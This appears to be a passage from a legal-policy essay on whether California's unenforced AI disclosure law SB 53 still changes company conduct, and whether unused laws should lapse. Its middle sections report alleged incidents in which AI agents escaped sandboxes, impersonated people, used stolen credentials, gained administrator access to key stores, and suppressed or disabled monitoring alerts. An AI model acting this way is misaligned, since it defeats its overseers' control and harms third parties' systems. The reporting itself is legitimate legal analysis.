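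The weakened bill passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Those margins suggest that a tougher version could also have passed, so the real obstacle was Governor Newsom's signature. He had already vetoed one bill, and the industry was spending heavily. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes two new political funds, one of them Meta's, set up to fight AI regulation. But outside audits were among the main recommendations of the experts Newsom himself had appointed, so vetoing a bill for including them would have been awkward. SB 1047 probably could not have become law in 2025, but SB 53 with audits might have if the legislature had sent it to Newsom.

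A stricter SB 53 would still have taken effect on January 1, 2026, without any additional lawyers to act on the auditors' findings. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, more firms break a law when it has stricter requirements but the chance of a fine stays the same.

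## The case that the mandate still changes conduct

Defenders of unenforced mandates point out that companies often obey laws even when they don't expect a fine. They argue that a disclosure law changes what companies expect of one another, and that a careful company will comply now in case the state funds enforcement later. They add that once a company publishes a statement about its safety practices, outsiders can use other laws to test whether it is true.

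### Coordination without penalties

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they couldn't communicate with. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. It is no better than many other meeting places, but people expected the other person to think of it too. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied the idea to law in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) and later in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). Suppose the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a bystander steps into the road and waves cars through. He can't fine anyone, but drivers follow his signals because each expects the others to follow them, and a driver who ignores him risks a crash. McAdams argues that a law can work the same way, by publicly picking out one way to behave. This requires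 the people involved to have some interest in coordinating, though they may disagree about which outcome is best.

McAdams and Janice Nadler tested this in 2005. The two players in each pair each chose whether to hold out for the larger share or give way, and both did badly if both held out. A message pointed to one outcome, with no penalty for ignoring it. Players tended to follow the message, even when they knew a spinner had picked it.

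Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, goes further in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). He points out that a new law is only ink on paper and does not change what anyone is able to do, including the police officers and judges who are supposed to enforce it. An officer writes a ticket partly because he expects trouble from his superiors if he doesn't, and they expect the same from theirs. On this account, any behavior a law brings about was already possible without it, if people had held the right beliefs about one another. Enforcement by a funded agency also rests on beliefs, so a law with such an agency differs from an unenforced one only in degree. But Basu's argument also explains why so many laws fail, because the shared expectation that everyone will ignore a law is just as stable as the expectation that everyone will follow it.

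A small example shows when expectations are enough to change conduct. Two AI developers, companies A and B, must each decide whether to publish their full safety test results or only a summary. The invented numbers below show how well each company does, with company A's result first.

| | B publishes full results | B publishes a summary |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes full results** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
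| **A publishes a summary** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A company that publishes full results alone does worst, because reporters write about its failures and have nothing to write about its rival's. If both publish, customers can compare them and neither stands out. A company that holds back while its rival publishes seems to be hiding something, so it gets 3 instead of 4. If both companies publish full results, or both publish summaries, neither gains by switching on its own.

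Each party's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If A believes that B will publish full results with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from publishing in full and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from publishing a summary. Full publication is better when *p* is above one half. A law that raised A's estimate from 40 to 60 percent would change A's decision, even though the table includes no fine.

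This result depends on the payoff of 3, however. If a company could get 5 by keeping quiet while its rival published, a summary would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Announcing the law would then have no effect, and only an expected fine greater than 1 would change the company's decision.

Publishing a safety framework looks more like the original table, since most large developers had published one before any law required it. Reporting an incident looks more like the version with the 5, because a company that admits to losing control of a model helps its competitors and gives its opponents evidence to use against it. SB 53 also keeps incident reports confidential, so companies can't see whether their rivals are filing them, which makes it hard to coordinate on filing. McAdams's theory therefore supports the law's public duties much better than its confidential ones.

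Expectations also matter inside a company. McAdams discusses smoking bans, which police rarely enforce but which make non-smokers more willing to ask a smoker to stop. A disclosure law similarly helps an engineer who objects when her manager wants to drop an embarrassing test result, because she can point out that the omission would be illegal. She doesn't need a regulator to back that argument, at least until her manager learns that other companies have left out results and nothing happened.

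### Switzerland's token fines

The best-known real-world evidence is Patricia Funk's *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (2007). Some Swiss cantons used to require citizens to vote and charged those who didn't a token fine. Schaffhausen, the only canton that still does this, charges six francs. Several other cantons abolished the duty in the later twentieth century. Funk compared turnout before and after abolition, using cantons that kept their laws unchanged to account for national trends. Turnout fell significantly in the cantons that abolished the duty. The fines were too small to explain this, so Funk concluded that the legal duty itself had led people to vote.

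A possible objection to the design is that a canton may abolish compulsory voting because its citizens have stopped thinking of voting as a duty, in which case turnout might have fallen anyway. Comparing the canton with others controls for national trends but not for a change of attitude within it.

The study is also an imperfect fit for AI disclosure. A non-voter who gets a token fine still learns that somebody checked the list. In early 2026, SB 53 had a penalty of up to $1 million but probably nobody funded to collect it. Funk's result suggests that a penalty can be tiny, but not that compliance can go unchecked. And since she studied what happens when a government removes a duty, her result is better evidence against repealing a weak law than for passing one.

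Funk's later work on postal voting found that turnout tended to fall where many people lived in small communities, even though voting by post is easier than going to a polling station. She attributes the fall to neighbors no longer being able to see who had gone to vote. By the same reasoning, a company may feel more pressure to publish a transparency report, which anyone can look for on its website, than to file a confidential incident report.

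### Complying in case the money comes

A company that ignored SB 53 in February 2026 was relying on the state to stay short of lawyers, but by July the legislature had funded eight posts at the Department of Justice. In February, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. A representative of the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors routinely respond this way, but it leaves companies unable to tell whether the office is investigating or lacks the staff to do so.

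Law firms also began advising clients on the new laws without waiting for the budget. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) set out the new duties for clients about two weeks after the governor signed the bill. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* warned AI companies that the dates in the state's new laws required "near-term compliance planning" and anticipated enforcement by the attorney general. Law firms have a reason to urge compliance work because they make money from it, but a company's directors are still more likely to read a lawyer's memo than a state budget.

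Fear of the fine alone can't explain much of the change in conduct. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the state will fund enforcement in time and a 25 percent chance that investigators would then discover its breach and win the maximum penalty. Its expected fine is 0.60 × 0.25 × $1 million, or $150,000, which is less than many AI companies pay one engineer. A careful company would worry more about the cost of defending a lawsuit and about what its internal documents might reveal.

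The threat of later enforcement also has a time limit. California law generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty and four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. If the one-year limit applies to SB 53, a company that failed to publish a report in January 2026 might be safe by early 2027, unless a court decides that the breach continues for as long as the report is missing. The prospect of later funding therefore gives companies the most reason to comply when they expect it within months, or when the same conduct breaks another law with a longer limit.

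### Using other laws to test a published statement

A company that says nothing about its safety practices can't easily be accused of lying about them, so where deception law is the only constraint, its lawyers will often advise it to say less. A disclosure mandate removes that option. Suppose a large developer has to publish a framework and writes in it that outside experts test every model before release. Anyone who can show that the developer released a model without that testing has the beginnings of a deception case, whether or not an agency enforces the mandate.

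Only the attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can sue, and so can district attorneys, some city attorneys, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the conduct.

Securities law puts similar pressure on companies that sell shares to the public. A company is liable to investors for important false statements in the registration document it files before a share sale, even if it did not intend to deceive them. If that document and the company's SB 53 framework described its safety testing differently, investors could use the discrepancy as evidence in a lawsuit.

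Contracts can turn a breach of SB 53 into a private dispute. Business customers commonly make suppliers promise to obey applicable laws, so a bank that buys an AI service might be able to cancel or claim damages if the developer breaks SB 53. Insurers ask applicants about their risks and can often refuse to pay if the answers were false. They can check those answers against the developer's published framework.

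Insurance may work least well for the main risks SB 53 addresses. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's registration document of November 10, 2026, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Insurers have less reason to examine the probability of such a loss closely if they expect it to exceed anything they could pay.

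The complaint shows how private groups can use what companies publish. Four nonprofit organizations, including Public Citizen, filed it on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In its opening pages they say that the companies "have been frank" about the danger, quote their executives and research papers on the risk of catastrophe, and argue that companies with such beliefs have no realistic plan to prevent harm. They ask for a court order, not damages. If candor can support a lawsuit as well as deception can, companies will publish less when they have a choice, and a duty to publish becomes more valuable. But the risk of being sued also gives companies a reason to make their mandatory frameworks vague, because a court can check a promise to run a named test before each release much more easily than a promise to take safety seriously.

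### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important case of this kind began on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The caption doesn't name SB 53.

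According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about the safety of its models and acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match. He also alleges that the attacks created a public nuisance, which would itself violate the Unfair Competition Law. Unusually, the deception claim also covers the behavior of the AI agents, which allegedly got into other organizations' systems by impersonating people and using stolen or false credentials.

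The rest of the deception claim is closer to an ordinary consumer case. OpenAI had assured users and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet. The state says the company broke its own internal policies, left safeguards off its experimental models, and spent the weeks before the attack ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped.

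OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as described by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents that the state describes, involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case the agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

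Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and filed suit less than seven weeks later. The state says OpenAI had by then handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. SB 53 gave his office no extra power to demand more.

OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) has the fullest version of the company's statement, in which OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to. No court has yet ruled on the suit or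 OpenAI's claims.

Bonta responded to the idea that AI needs its own rules first by saying that people who build new technology are not above the law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he compared AI models to cars and toys at his press conference. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (California Attorney General's Office) had already advised AI developers that consumer protection law applied to them.

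The suit shows that a state can use general law to challenge a frontier developer's safety claims. It is less clear that SB 53 helped. The complaint's introduction refers to assurances that OpenAI gave repeatedly as it developed its products, but doesn't tie them to a document that SB 53 required. If the company made those statements voluntarily, California could have brought the same deception claim without SB 53. Defenders of the mandate would have better evidence if the state proved that a company had lied in a framework or transparency report that it published only because the law required it.

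The suit also does not show that a disclosure law can work without public lawyers. The complaint lists eight state attorneys below Bonta, as many people as the budget provides for the Department of Justice's entire SB 53 team, which includes staff who are not lawyers. The advantage of consumer protection law is that California already pays an office to enforce it. A state without such an office could use this route only if private plaintiffs took the office's place.

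The money at stake depends on how a court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If the court counted 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted a million misled customers, the total for one defendant would be $2.5 billion. The state is also seeking restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. A court order to change how the company tests its models might matter more than the money, since SB 53 sets no safety standard that a court could enforce.

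Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites an OpenAI research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The theory predicts this, since other people can use what a company publishes. It also gives companies a reason not to publish similar findings when no law requires it.

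### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face weakens the case that SB 53 changes what companies disclose. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21 even though, by the state's own reading, the law did not require a report. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

The attack fell outside SB 53's definitions because it injured nobody and was far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. The closest category covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

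A defender of the law might reply that SB 53 had already made disclosure the expected response to a serious incident, so OpenAI followed the law's spirit where its text did not apply. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed quickly, which does look like coordination on a new norm. But OpenAI's announcement may have set that norm without the statute. Silence was also risky for OpenAI, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

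If the figures in the state's complaint are right, OpenAI made public 27 of more than 80 losses of control, or about a third at most, which suggests that voluntary disclosure has limits. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that from the total. SB 53 would not have filled the gap, since most of these incidents probably fell outside its definitions too.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, becoming the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. A deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident never starts if the developer fails to notice the attack. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal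 controls.

The coordination theory may explain the request. OpenAI had already suffered the bad publicity that comes with disclosing first, and a wider duty would make its rivals disclose similar incidents. In the table above, this would move OpenAI from the worst result, 1, to the best, 4. OpenAI would have had less reason to ask for the amendment if it had expected every company to ignore the amended law. But requesting regulation is also an easy way to repair a reputation after an embarrassing attack. The request is also weaker evidence about unenforced mandates because California had by then been funding SB 53's enforcement for nearly two months.

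OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, where agents got into customers' datasets, but not the episode in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved.

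## The case that an unused mandate should lapse

An unenforced mandate remains law until the legislature repeals it. Some legal scholars think courts should be able to declare that such a law has lapsed before then. They argue that a law nobody enforces has probably lost public support, that people who ignore it have no fair warning when an official finally enforces it, and that the official can use it against anyone he dislikes.

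In the early 1960s, Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argued that an unenforced law may no longer have public support. Repealing a law takes effort, and people rarely organize against one that never affects them, so an unenforced law can stay on the books for decades after it has lost majority support. Bickel thought that a prosecutor who revives such a law is in effect making a new one, because no current legislature has shown that it wants the old one applied. He wanted courts to throw out the prosecution without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Legislators could then pass the law again if they still wanted it.

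*Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022) builds on Bickel and defines a dead crime as one that people openly commit, that officials have long left unpunished and whose prohibition no longer reflects majority views. Such crimes do damage because officials can revive them. In the 1990s an Idaho prosecutor charged eight pregnant high school students and their boyfriends with fornication. In 2018 a New Jersey police officer used a century-old law requiring bicycle bells to stop a Black cyclist who he thought was acting suspiciously. Johnson compares dead crimes to vague laws, since both leave officials free to decide who has committed an offense. Legislators have little reason to repeal them, because passing a law earns legislators credit and leaves prosecutors with the hard choices about whom to charge.

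How well the argument for lapse fits an AI disclosure law depends on why nobody enforces the law. Prosecutors stopped charging people with adultery largely because the public no longer thought it a matter for the police. If California had no lawyer funded for SB 53 in early 2026, that was because of the budget calendar, not a loss of support. Ten budgets in a row without money would be better evidence of lost support, but still not conclusive. Bickel explained why opponents of an unenforced law don't bother to repeal it, and Edelman why its supporters may not notice that nobody enforces it. If both were right, public silence about the law is weak evidence of what anyone thinks of it.

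The fair-warning argument is weak for today's frontier developers, whose law firms sent them memos on SB 53 within weeks. It might be stronger in twenty years, when inflation and cheaper computing will have pushed more companies over the act's revenue and computing thresholds. If nobody had filed a report in all that time, a newcomer could reasonably assume that the duty no longer mattered.

Johnson limits his proposal to crimes, noting that civil laws fall into disuse less often because private litigants keep finding them useful. Private litigants can do little to keep SB 53 in use, so its disclosure duties could go unused if the attorney general's office lost interest.

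### From Rome to the American rule

The Roman jurist Julian wrote that statutes could lapse "by desuetude with the tacit consent of all". The Romans thought custom could repeal a law because it could also make one. Roman lawyers looked for public disregard so widespread and prolonged that it amounted to a custom. Disuse alone was not enough, because a law might go unenforced when nobody broke it or when the emperor chose to be lenient.

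The doctrine faded in the later Middle Ages, when kings claimed that only they could cancel their commands. It survived in Scotland, where courts gave custom the same standing as written law. They held that acts passed by the Scottish Parliament before the 1707 union with England could lapse through disuse. A Scottish judge explained in 1931 that an act lapsed only if a contrary practice was so settled that it set up a "counter law", and that neglect alone was not enough, however long it lasted.

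English courts took a long time to settle that a statute remains in force even if it is never used. Henry VII raised money by prosecuting people under forgotten statutes, and the magistrates who helped him were later convicted themselves. In 1712 a court refused to apply a seven-year-old statute because nobody had ever followed it. But William Blackstone, whose commentaries trained generations of lawyers, insisted that no custom could prevail against an act of Parliament, and modern English judges agree. The legal philosopher John Austin gave a theoretical basis for this view, arguing that a law is a command and remains one even if everybody disobeys it.

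Some American courts briefly accepted desuetude. In 1840 Iowa's supreme court declined to apply a thirty-year-old ban on settling public land, which settlers had ignored from the start. Courts in South Carolina and Pennsylvania ruled similarly in the 1850s. Within a few decades the states that had accepted the doctrine rejected it, reasoning that only a legislature may repeal a statute. They applied this rule even when the results were harsh. Pennsylvania, for example, punished Philadelphia fireworks sellers under a 163-year-old statute that a published digest of the state's laws had described as obsolete.

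The U.S. Supreme Court took the same view in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). Two local acts from 1872 and 1873 made it an offense for restaurants in Washington to refuse to serve Black customers. Prosecutors charged a restaurant company under the acts after officials had left them unenforced for more than 75 years. The court held that the executive's failure to enforce a law "does not result in its modification or repeal" and allowed the prosecution to go ahead.

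*Thompson* is a difficult case for the view that disuse amounts to consent. Restaurants had openly broken the law for three generations and officials had let them, but the people it protected had never agreed to give it up. The same could be true of a disclosure law. Companies that ignore it and officials who let them would establish the custom of disuse, but the law is meant to benefit people in neither group.

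### West Virginia's test

West Virginia is the only state whose highest court accepts desuetude as a defense to prosecution. Its leading case began in 1986, when the owner of an oil company discovered that his manager had been embezzling. An audit put the loss at $395,515. The owner's son, a lawyer, offered the manager a choice between a repayment plan and prosecution. The state bar's ethics committee wanted the son publicly reprimanded. His offer also appeared to violate a 1923 statute against taking money in return for not prosecuting a crime. The last reported prosecution under that statute was in 1938.

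Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz*, dismissed the charges and held that the statute no longer applied to a victim who sought only his own money back. Under the court's test, a penal statute may become void if it meets three conditions:

- It prohibits only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them, which lawyers call *malum prohibitum*, and not acts that are wrong in themselves, or *malum in se*.
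- People have violated it openly and pervasively for a long period.
- Officials have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The court's underlying concern was whether a defendant had fair notice that he might be prosecuted. Murder stays a crime no matter how long prosecutors ignore it, because everyone knows it is wrong. A legislature that disagrees with the court can revive a lapsed statute by passing it again.

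SB 53 might fall outside the test, which covers "penal" statutes, because its penalties are civil and don't include prison. American courts seldom treat a penalty as criminal when the legislature has labeled it civil. West Virginia's court once applied desuetude to a civil claim. In *SER Justin S. Golden, Sr. v. Hon. Tod J. Kaufman, Judge*, decided in 2014, it said that a husband's right to sue his wife's lover had "lapsed into desuetude". But judges had created that right, so the court could end it without overriding a legislature.

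The fairness argument, however, applies to civil as well as criminal penalties. A company facing a $1 million civil penalty needs notice at least as much as a person facing a $100 criminal fine. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency findings against broadcasters because the agency had not given them fair notice of its stricter policy. A court that accepted desuetude for reasons of fairness could therefore extend it to civil penalties, but that would be a new step.

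Most of SB 53 would satisfy the condition about wrongfulness. Releasing a model without a transparency report, for example, is wrong only because the act requires one. But the act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and lying to the public about a danger would be wrong without the act. That ban could therefore survive even if the duties to publish and report lapsed.

The requirement of a long period without enforcement is a much bigger obstacle. The ACLU of West Virginia's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a brief in a later case, counts 54, 45 and 22 years without enforcement in the state's desuetude decisions. SB 53 is less than a year old. Some large developers also follow it, or at least publish the documents it calls for, which makes it harder to argue that violation is pervasive.

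### The pawnbroker's reports

The closest precedent for an AI disclosure law involves a West Virginia pawnshop. A 1981 state law required anyone who bought precious metals or gems as a business to get proof of ownership from the seller, record each purchase in a permanent book and report it to the police chief or sheriff within 24 hours. A violation was a felony punishable by up to two years in prison. In 2001 Fayette County indicted Charles Canterbury, who had run a pawnshop there for about ten years.

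In *State Ex Rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003), the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals stopped a trial under a twenty-year-old reporting statute. The county sheriff had testified that he believed nobody had ever enforced the statute in the county, and that he had found no record of enforcement in his files. A defense investigator surveyed local businesses that bought or pawned the goods it covered, and the prosecution accepted that none of them was sending reports. The assistant prosecutor argued that the offense fell within the Ten Commandments because it was linked to theft, but the trial judge pointed out that Canterbury was not charged with stealing. The prosecutor also argued that the statute was too young to lapse. The Supreme Court of Appeals rejected both arguments.

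*Canterbury* shows that a reporting duty can lapse through disuse, at least in West Virginia, even though people break it by staying silent. A dealer who buys gold every week should be sending reports every week, so an empty file at the sheriff's office meant that dealers were breaking the law. An empty inbox at OES, however, might only mean that there were no incidents, so SB 53's confidential duties would be harder to declare lapsed than its public ones.

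The sheriff's testimony and the survey were enough for the judges to find a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement. They did not ask why Fayette County had never enforced the statute, and no official seems to have announced a decision to ignore it. By that reasoning, twenty years of budgets with no money to enforce SB 53 would probably count as a policy too.

### An old abortion ban

A 2022 dispute produced a stricter view of what counts as a policy. A nineteenth-century West Virginia statute made performing an abortion a felony, punishable by three to ten years in prison. It went unenforced after the Supreme Court recognized a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). When the Court overturned *Roe* in June 2022, the state's only outpatient abortion clinic stopped providing abortions and sued five days later. It mainly argued that newer laws regulating abortion had replaced the old ban.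 Alternatively, it argued that the ban had lapsed through desuetude, because the clinic had publicly provided abortions since 1976.

Judge Tera Salango blocked the ban on July 18, finding that the clinic was likely to succeed on both arguments. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Salango (2022) quoted state officials' doubts about whether the ban still applied. The governor had called the state's abortion laws archaic. According to WV MetroNews' *Judge’s order halting criminal abortion law cites comments by AG, governor* (2022), the speaker of the House of Delegates had complained that the attorney general's published legal opinion supported the people suing him.

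On appeal, the West Virginia Attorney General's Office called the state "the loneliest of outliers" in its *Opening Brief of Petitioner* and asked the court to abandon desuetude altogether. The brief also argued, more narrowly, that the ban had been unenforceable rather than merely unenforced. It said that officials had not decided to ignore the ban, because *Roe* had prevented them from applying it, and that the clinic had not violated the ban, because federal law had protected what it did. It added that the clinic had shown it knew about the ban by closing its abortion service as soon as *Roe* fell.

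An attorney general with no budget for SB 53 could borrow this argument, saying that his office had asked for staff and had been unable to enforce the act. The comparison is imperfect because a court ruling forbids enforcement, while a lack of funding only makes it difficult, and the attorney general could move a lawyer from other work. The legislature would also have chosen each year, in a public document, not to pay for enforcement. A spending rider is closer to the position under *Roe* because it forbids officials to act. But it also suggests that legislators considered the law and preferred to suspend it rather than repeal it, which is poor evidence that they wanted it to lapse.

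The state's highest court never chose between these positions. In September the legislature passed a new abortion ban that expressly repealed the old one, and the court dismissed the appeal as moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Women's Health Center of West Virginia v. Miller*. Bickel might have approved of the procedure, because a judge declined to let prosecutors revive an old statute and elected legislators then decided what the law should be. But they chose another ban, so the old one's fifty years of disuse was a bad guide to what the legislature wanted.

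Johnson would change the test so that a desuetude defense is easier to raise but harder to win. A defendant would first show that people had openly disregarded the law, and officials had not meaningfully enforced it, for a material period. That period could be short if customs had changed quickly. The state would then have to prove that it still had a substantial interest in preventing the harm and that the law directly advanced that interest. Under this test, California could easily show that SB 53 serves an interest in preventing a catastrophe, but it would have more trouble showing that incident reports help prevent one if nobody reads them.

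### What a company can argue elsewhere

SB 53 is a California law, and California's courts follow the general American rule that a statute does not lapse through disuse. A developer sued under it after years without enforcement would need a defense other than desuetude, and the available ones offer less protection.

The best-known example of a law without enforcement funding comes from Congress. Since 2014, a spending rider has barred the federal Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court decided ten cases from California and Washington in which defendants relied on the rider. It held that the department could not spend money prosecuting people who had fully complied with their state's medical marijuana law. But it warned that those people had no immunity, because they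 were still committing federal crimes. Congress could restore the funding at any time, and prosecutors could then charge them for crimes committed while the rider was in force, up to five years after the offense.

Official inaction helps a company more when the law is unclear. *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) concerned two drug company sales representatives who claimed overtime pay. Their industry had treated such staff as exempt for decades, and the Labor Department had never objected. The department then supported the representatives, using a new interpretation of its own rules. The Supreme Court ruled for the company. It refused to defer to the new interpretation because it followed "a very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction" and would have imposed huge liability for past conduct.

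*Christopher* would not help a developer that failed to publish a framework, since SB 53 plainly requires one. It might help in a dispute over what counts as a critical safety incident. If the state adopted a broader interpretation and sought penalties for not reporting past attacks like the one on Hugging Face, companies could quote the OES official who said the law did not require a report.

An express promise not to enforce a law would be even more useful. Johnson cites the legal scholar Zachary Price's argument that people who rely on such a promise should have a constitutional defense. California's attorney general has made no such promise about SB 53.

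People who want the law enforced have an even harder time in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. An agency has to weigh its chance of winning against its resources and other priorities, and judges are badly placed to do this for it. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency meaningful standards for using its enforcement powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Take Care Clause and Executive Discretion in the Enforcement of Law* (2014). Courts have also left room to intervene when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities.

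Plaintiffs also have to show that non-enforcement has injured them in a way a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Texas could not challenge the federal government's policy on which immigrants to arrest. Alito (2023) dissented, objecting that the decision left Congress with only political tools, such as impeachment or withholding funds, against a president who disobeys a law. Withholding funds does not help a legislature that thinks an agency is doing too little.

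California's rules are similar to these federal ones in the respect that matters most here. A California court can order an official to perform a duty that involves no discretion, such as producing OES's annual report on incidents. It will not normally order the attorney general to sue a particular company, and it cannot order the legislature to appropriate the money.

None of this makes non-enforcement lawful. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) points out that the Supreme Court has never made clear whether the executive has an absolute power not to enforce the law or a limited power whose use judges decline to review. Either way, the statute remains in force, and the next attorney general can apply it.

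### A report missed during a two-year gap

Time limits for lawsuits determine which past violations that attorney general could sue over. SB 53 sets no limit for penalties, so the general one-year limit in section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure applies. Suits under the Unfair Competition Law have a four-year limit, set by section 17208 of the Business and Professions Code. California's supreme court ruled in *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000) that this limit applies even when the suit is based on a breach of another law with a shorter one.

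Suppose the legislature stops funding SB 53's enforcement in July 2027 and starts again two years later. Two weeks after the funding stops, a large developer releases a model without the required transparency report.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Funding for enforcement ends |
| July 15, 2027 | The developer releases the model without a report |
| July 15, 2028 | The state's year to sue for SB 53's penalty runs out |
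| July 1, 2029 | Funding returns |
| July 15, 2031 | The state's four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law run out |

By the time the attorney general has lawyers for the case, the penalty of up to $1 million has been unavailable for nearly a year. He still has two years to argue that the missing report was an unlawful business practice, but the maximum penalty for that is $2,500 per violation. He could also ask for a court order. The developer might reasonably find these consequences acceptable.

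The larger penalty could survive if a breach continues for as long as a document is missing, but this argument works better for some duties than for others. A large developer must keep a framework published on its website, so each day without one looks like a new breach. Transparency reports and incident reports each have a single due date, so a court could more easily find that a company breaches those duties once, on the day the deadline passes.

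The year might also expire before anyone outside the company knows there was an incident to report. California courts sometimes start the limitations period only when a plaintiff discovers the wrong, or should have. But in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to do this for a government agency seeking fraud penalties under the general federal time limit. California judges don't have to follow that decision when they apply a state statute, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

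The marijuana growers in *McIntosh* faced a five-year time limit, so they could still be prosecuted for old conduct if funding returned within that period. With a one-year limit, a funding gap longer than a year puts the oldest breaches beyond penalty. This weakens the case for desuetude, because the limit already protects companies from penalties for old breaches while leaving the duty in place for new ones. The limit does not protect a company that follows a twenty-year industry practice and is then sued over last month's release. A public warning before enforcement resumes would remove most of that unfairness, and the attorney general could issue one without a change in the law.

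### Sunset clauses

A legislature can avoid arguments about custom and disuse by giving a law an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should expire after 19 years. The legal scholar Richard Myers has proposed a constitutional amendment that would end every American criminal law after 25 years. Johnson rejects the idea for criminal codes, because renewing laws would leave legislators time for little else and because the law against murder would come up for renewal along with minor ones.

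Neither objection has much force against a sunset clause in a single AI disclosure law. Renewal would take one bill, and the law will probably need revision anyway. SB 53's computing threshold may mean little in 2031, and the legislature can ignore the Department of Technology's yearly advice on the act's definitions. An expiry date would make legislators decide whether to keep the act, as Bickel wanted the courts to do, but at a time everyone knew in advance. Legislators could then ask how many reports the state had received and whether anyone had read them.

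The disadvantage of a sunset clause is that delay benefits the law's opponents. They would need a majority to repeal a permanent law, but they can end an expiring one just by preventing a vote on renewal. The AI industry would also know from the renewal date when to spend its political money.

A worse problem with a lapse rule based on disuse is that the officials who are supposed to enforce a law could end it by doing nothing. The U.S. Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Price (2014), in *Enforcement Discretion*, observes that this seems to require full enforcement, even though presidents cite the same clause as the source of their discretion. California's constitution gives the attorney general a similar duty to see that state laws are adequately enforced. If disuse could repeal a law, an official who neglected this duty for long enough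 would gain the legislature's power to repeal.

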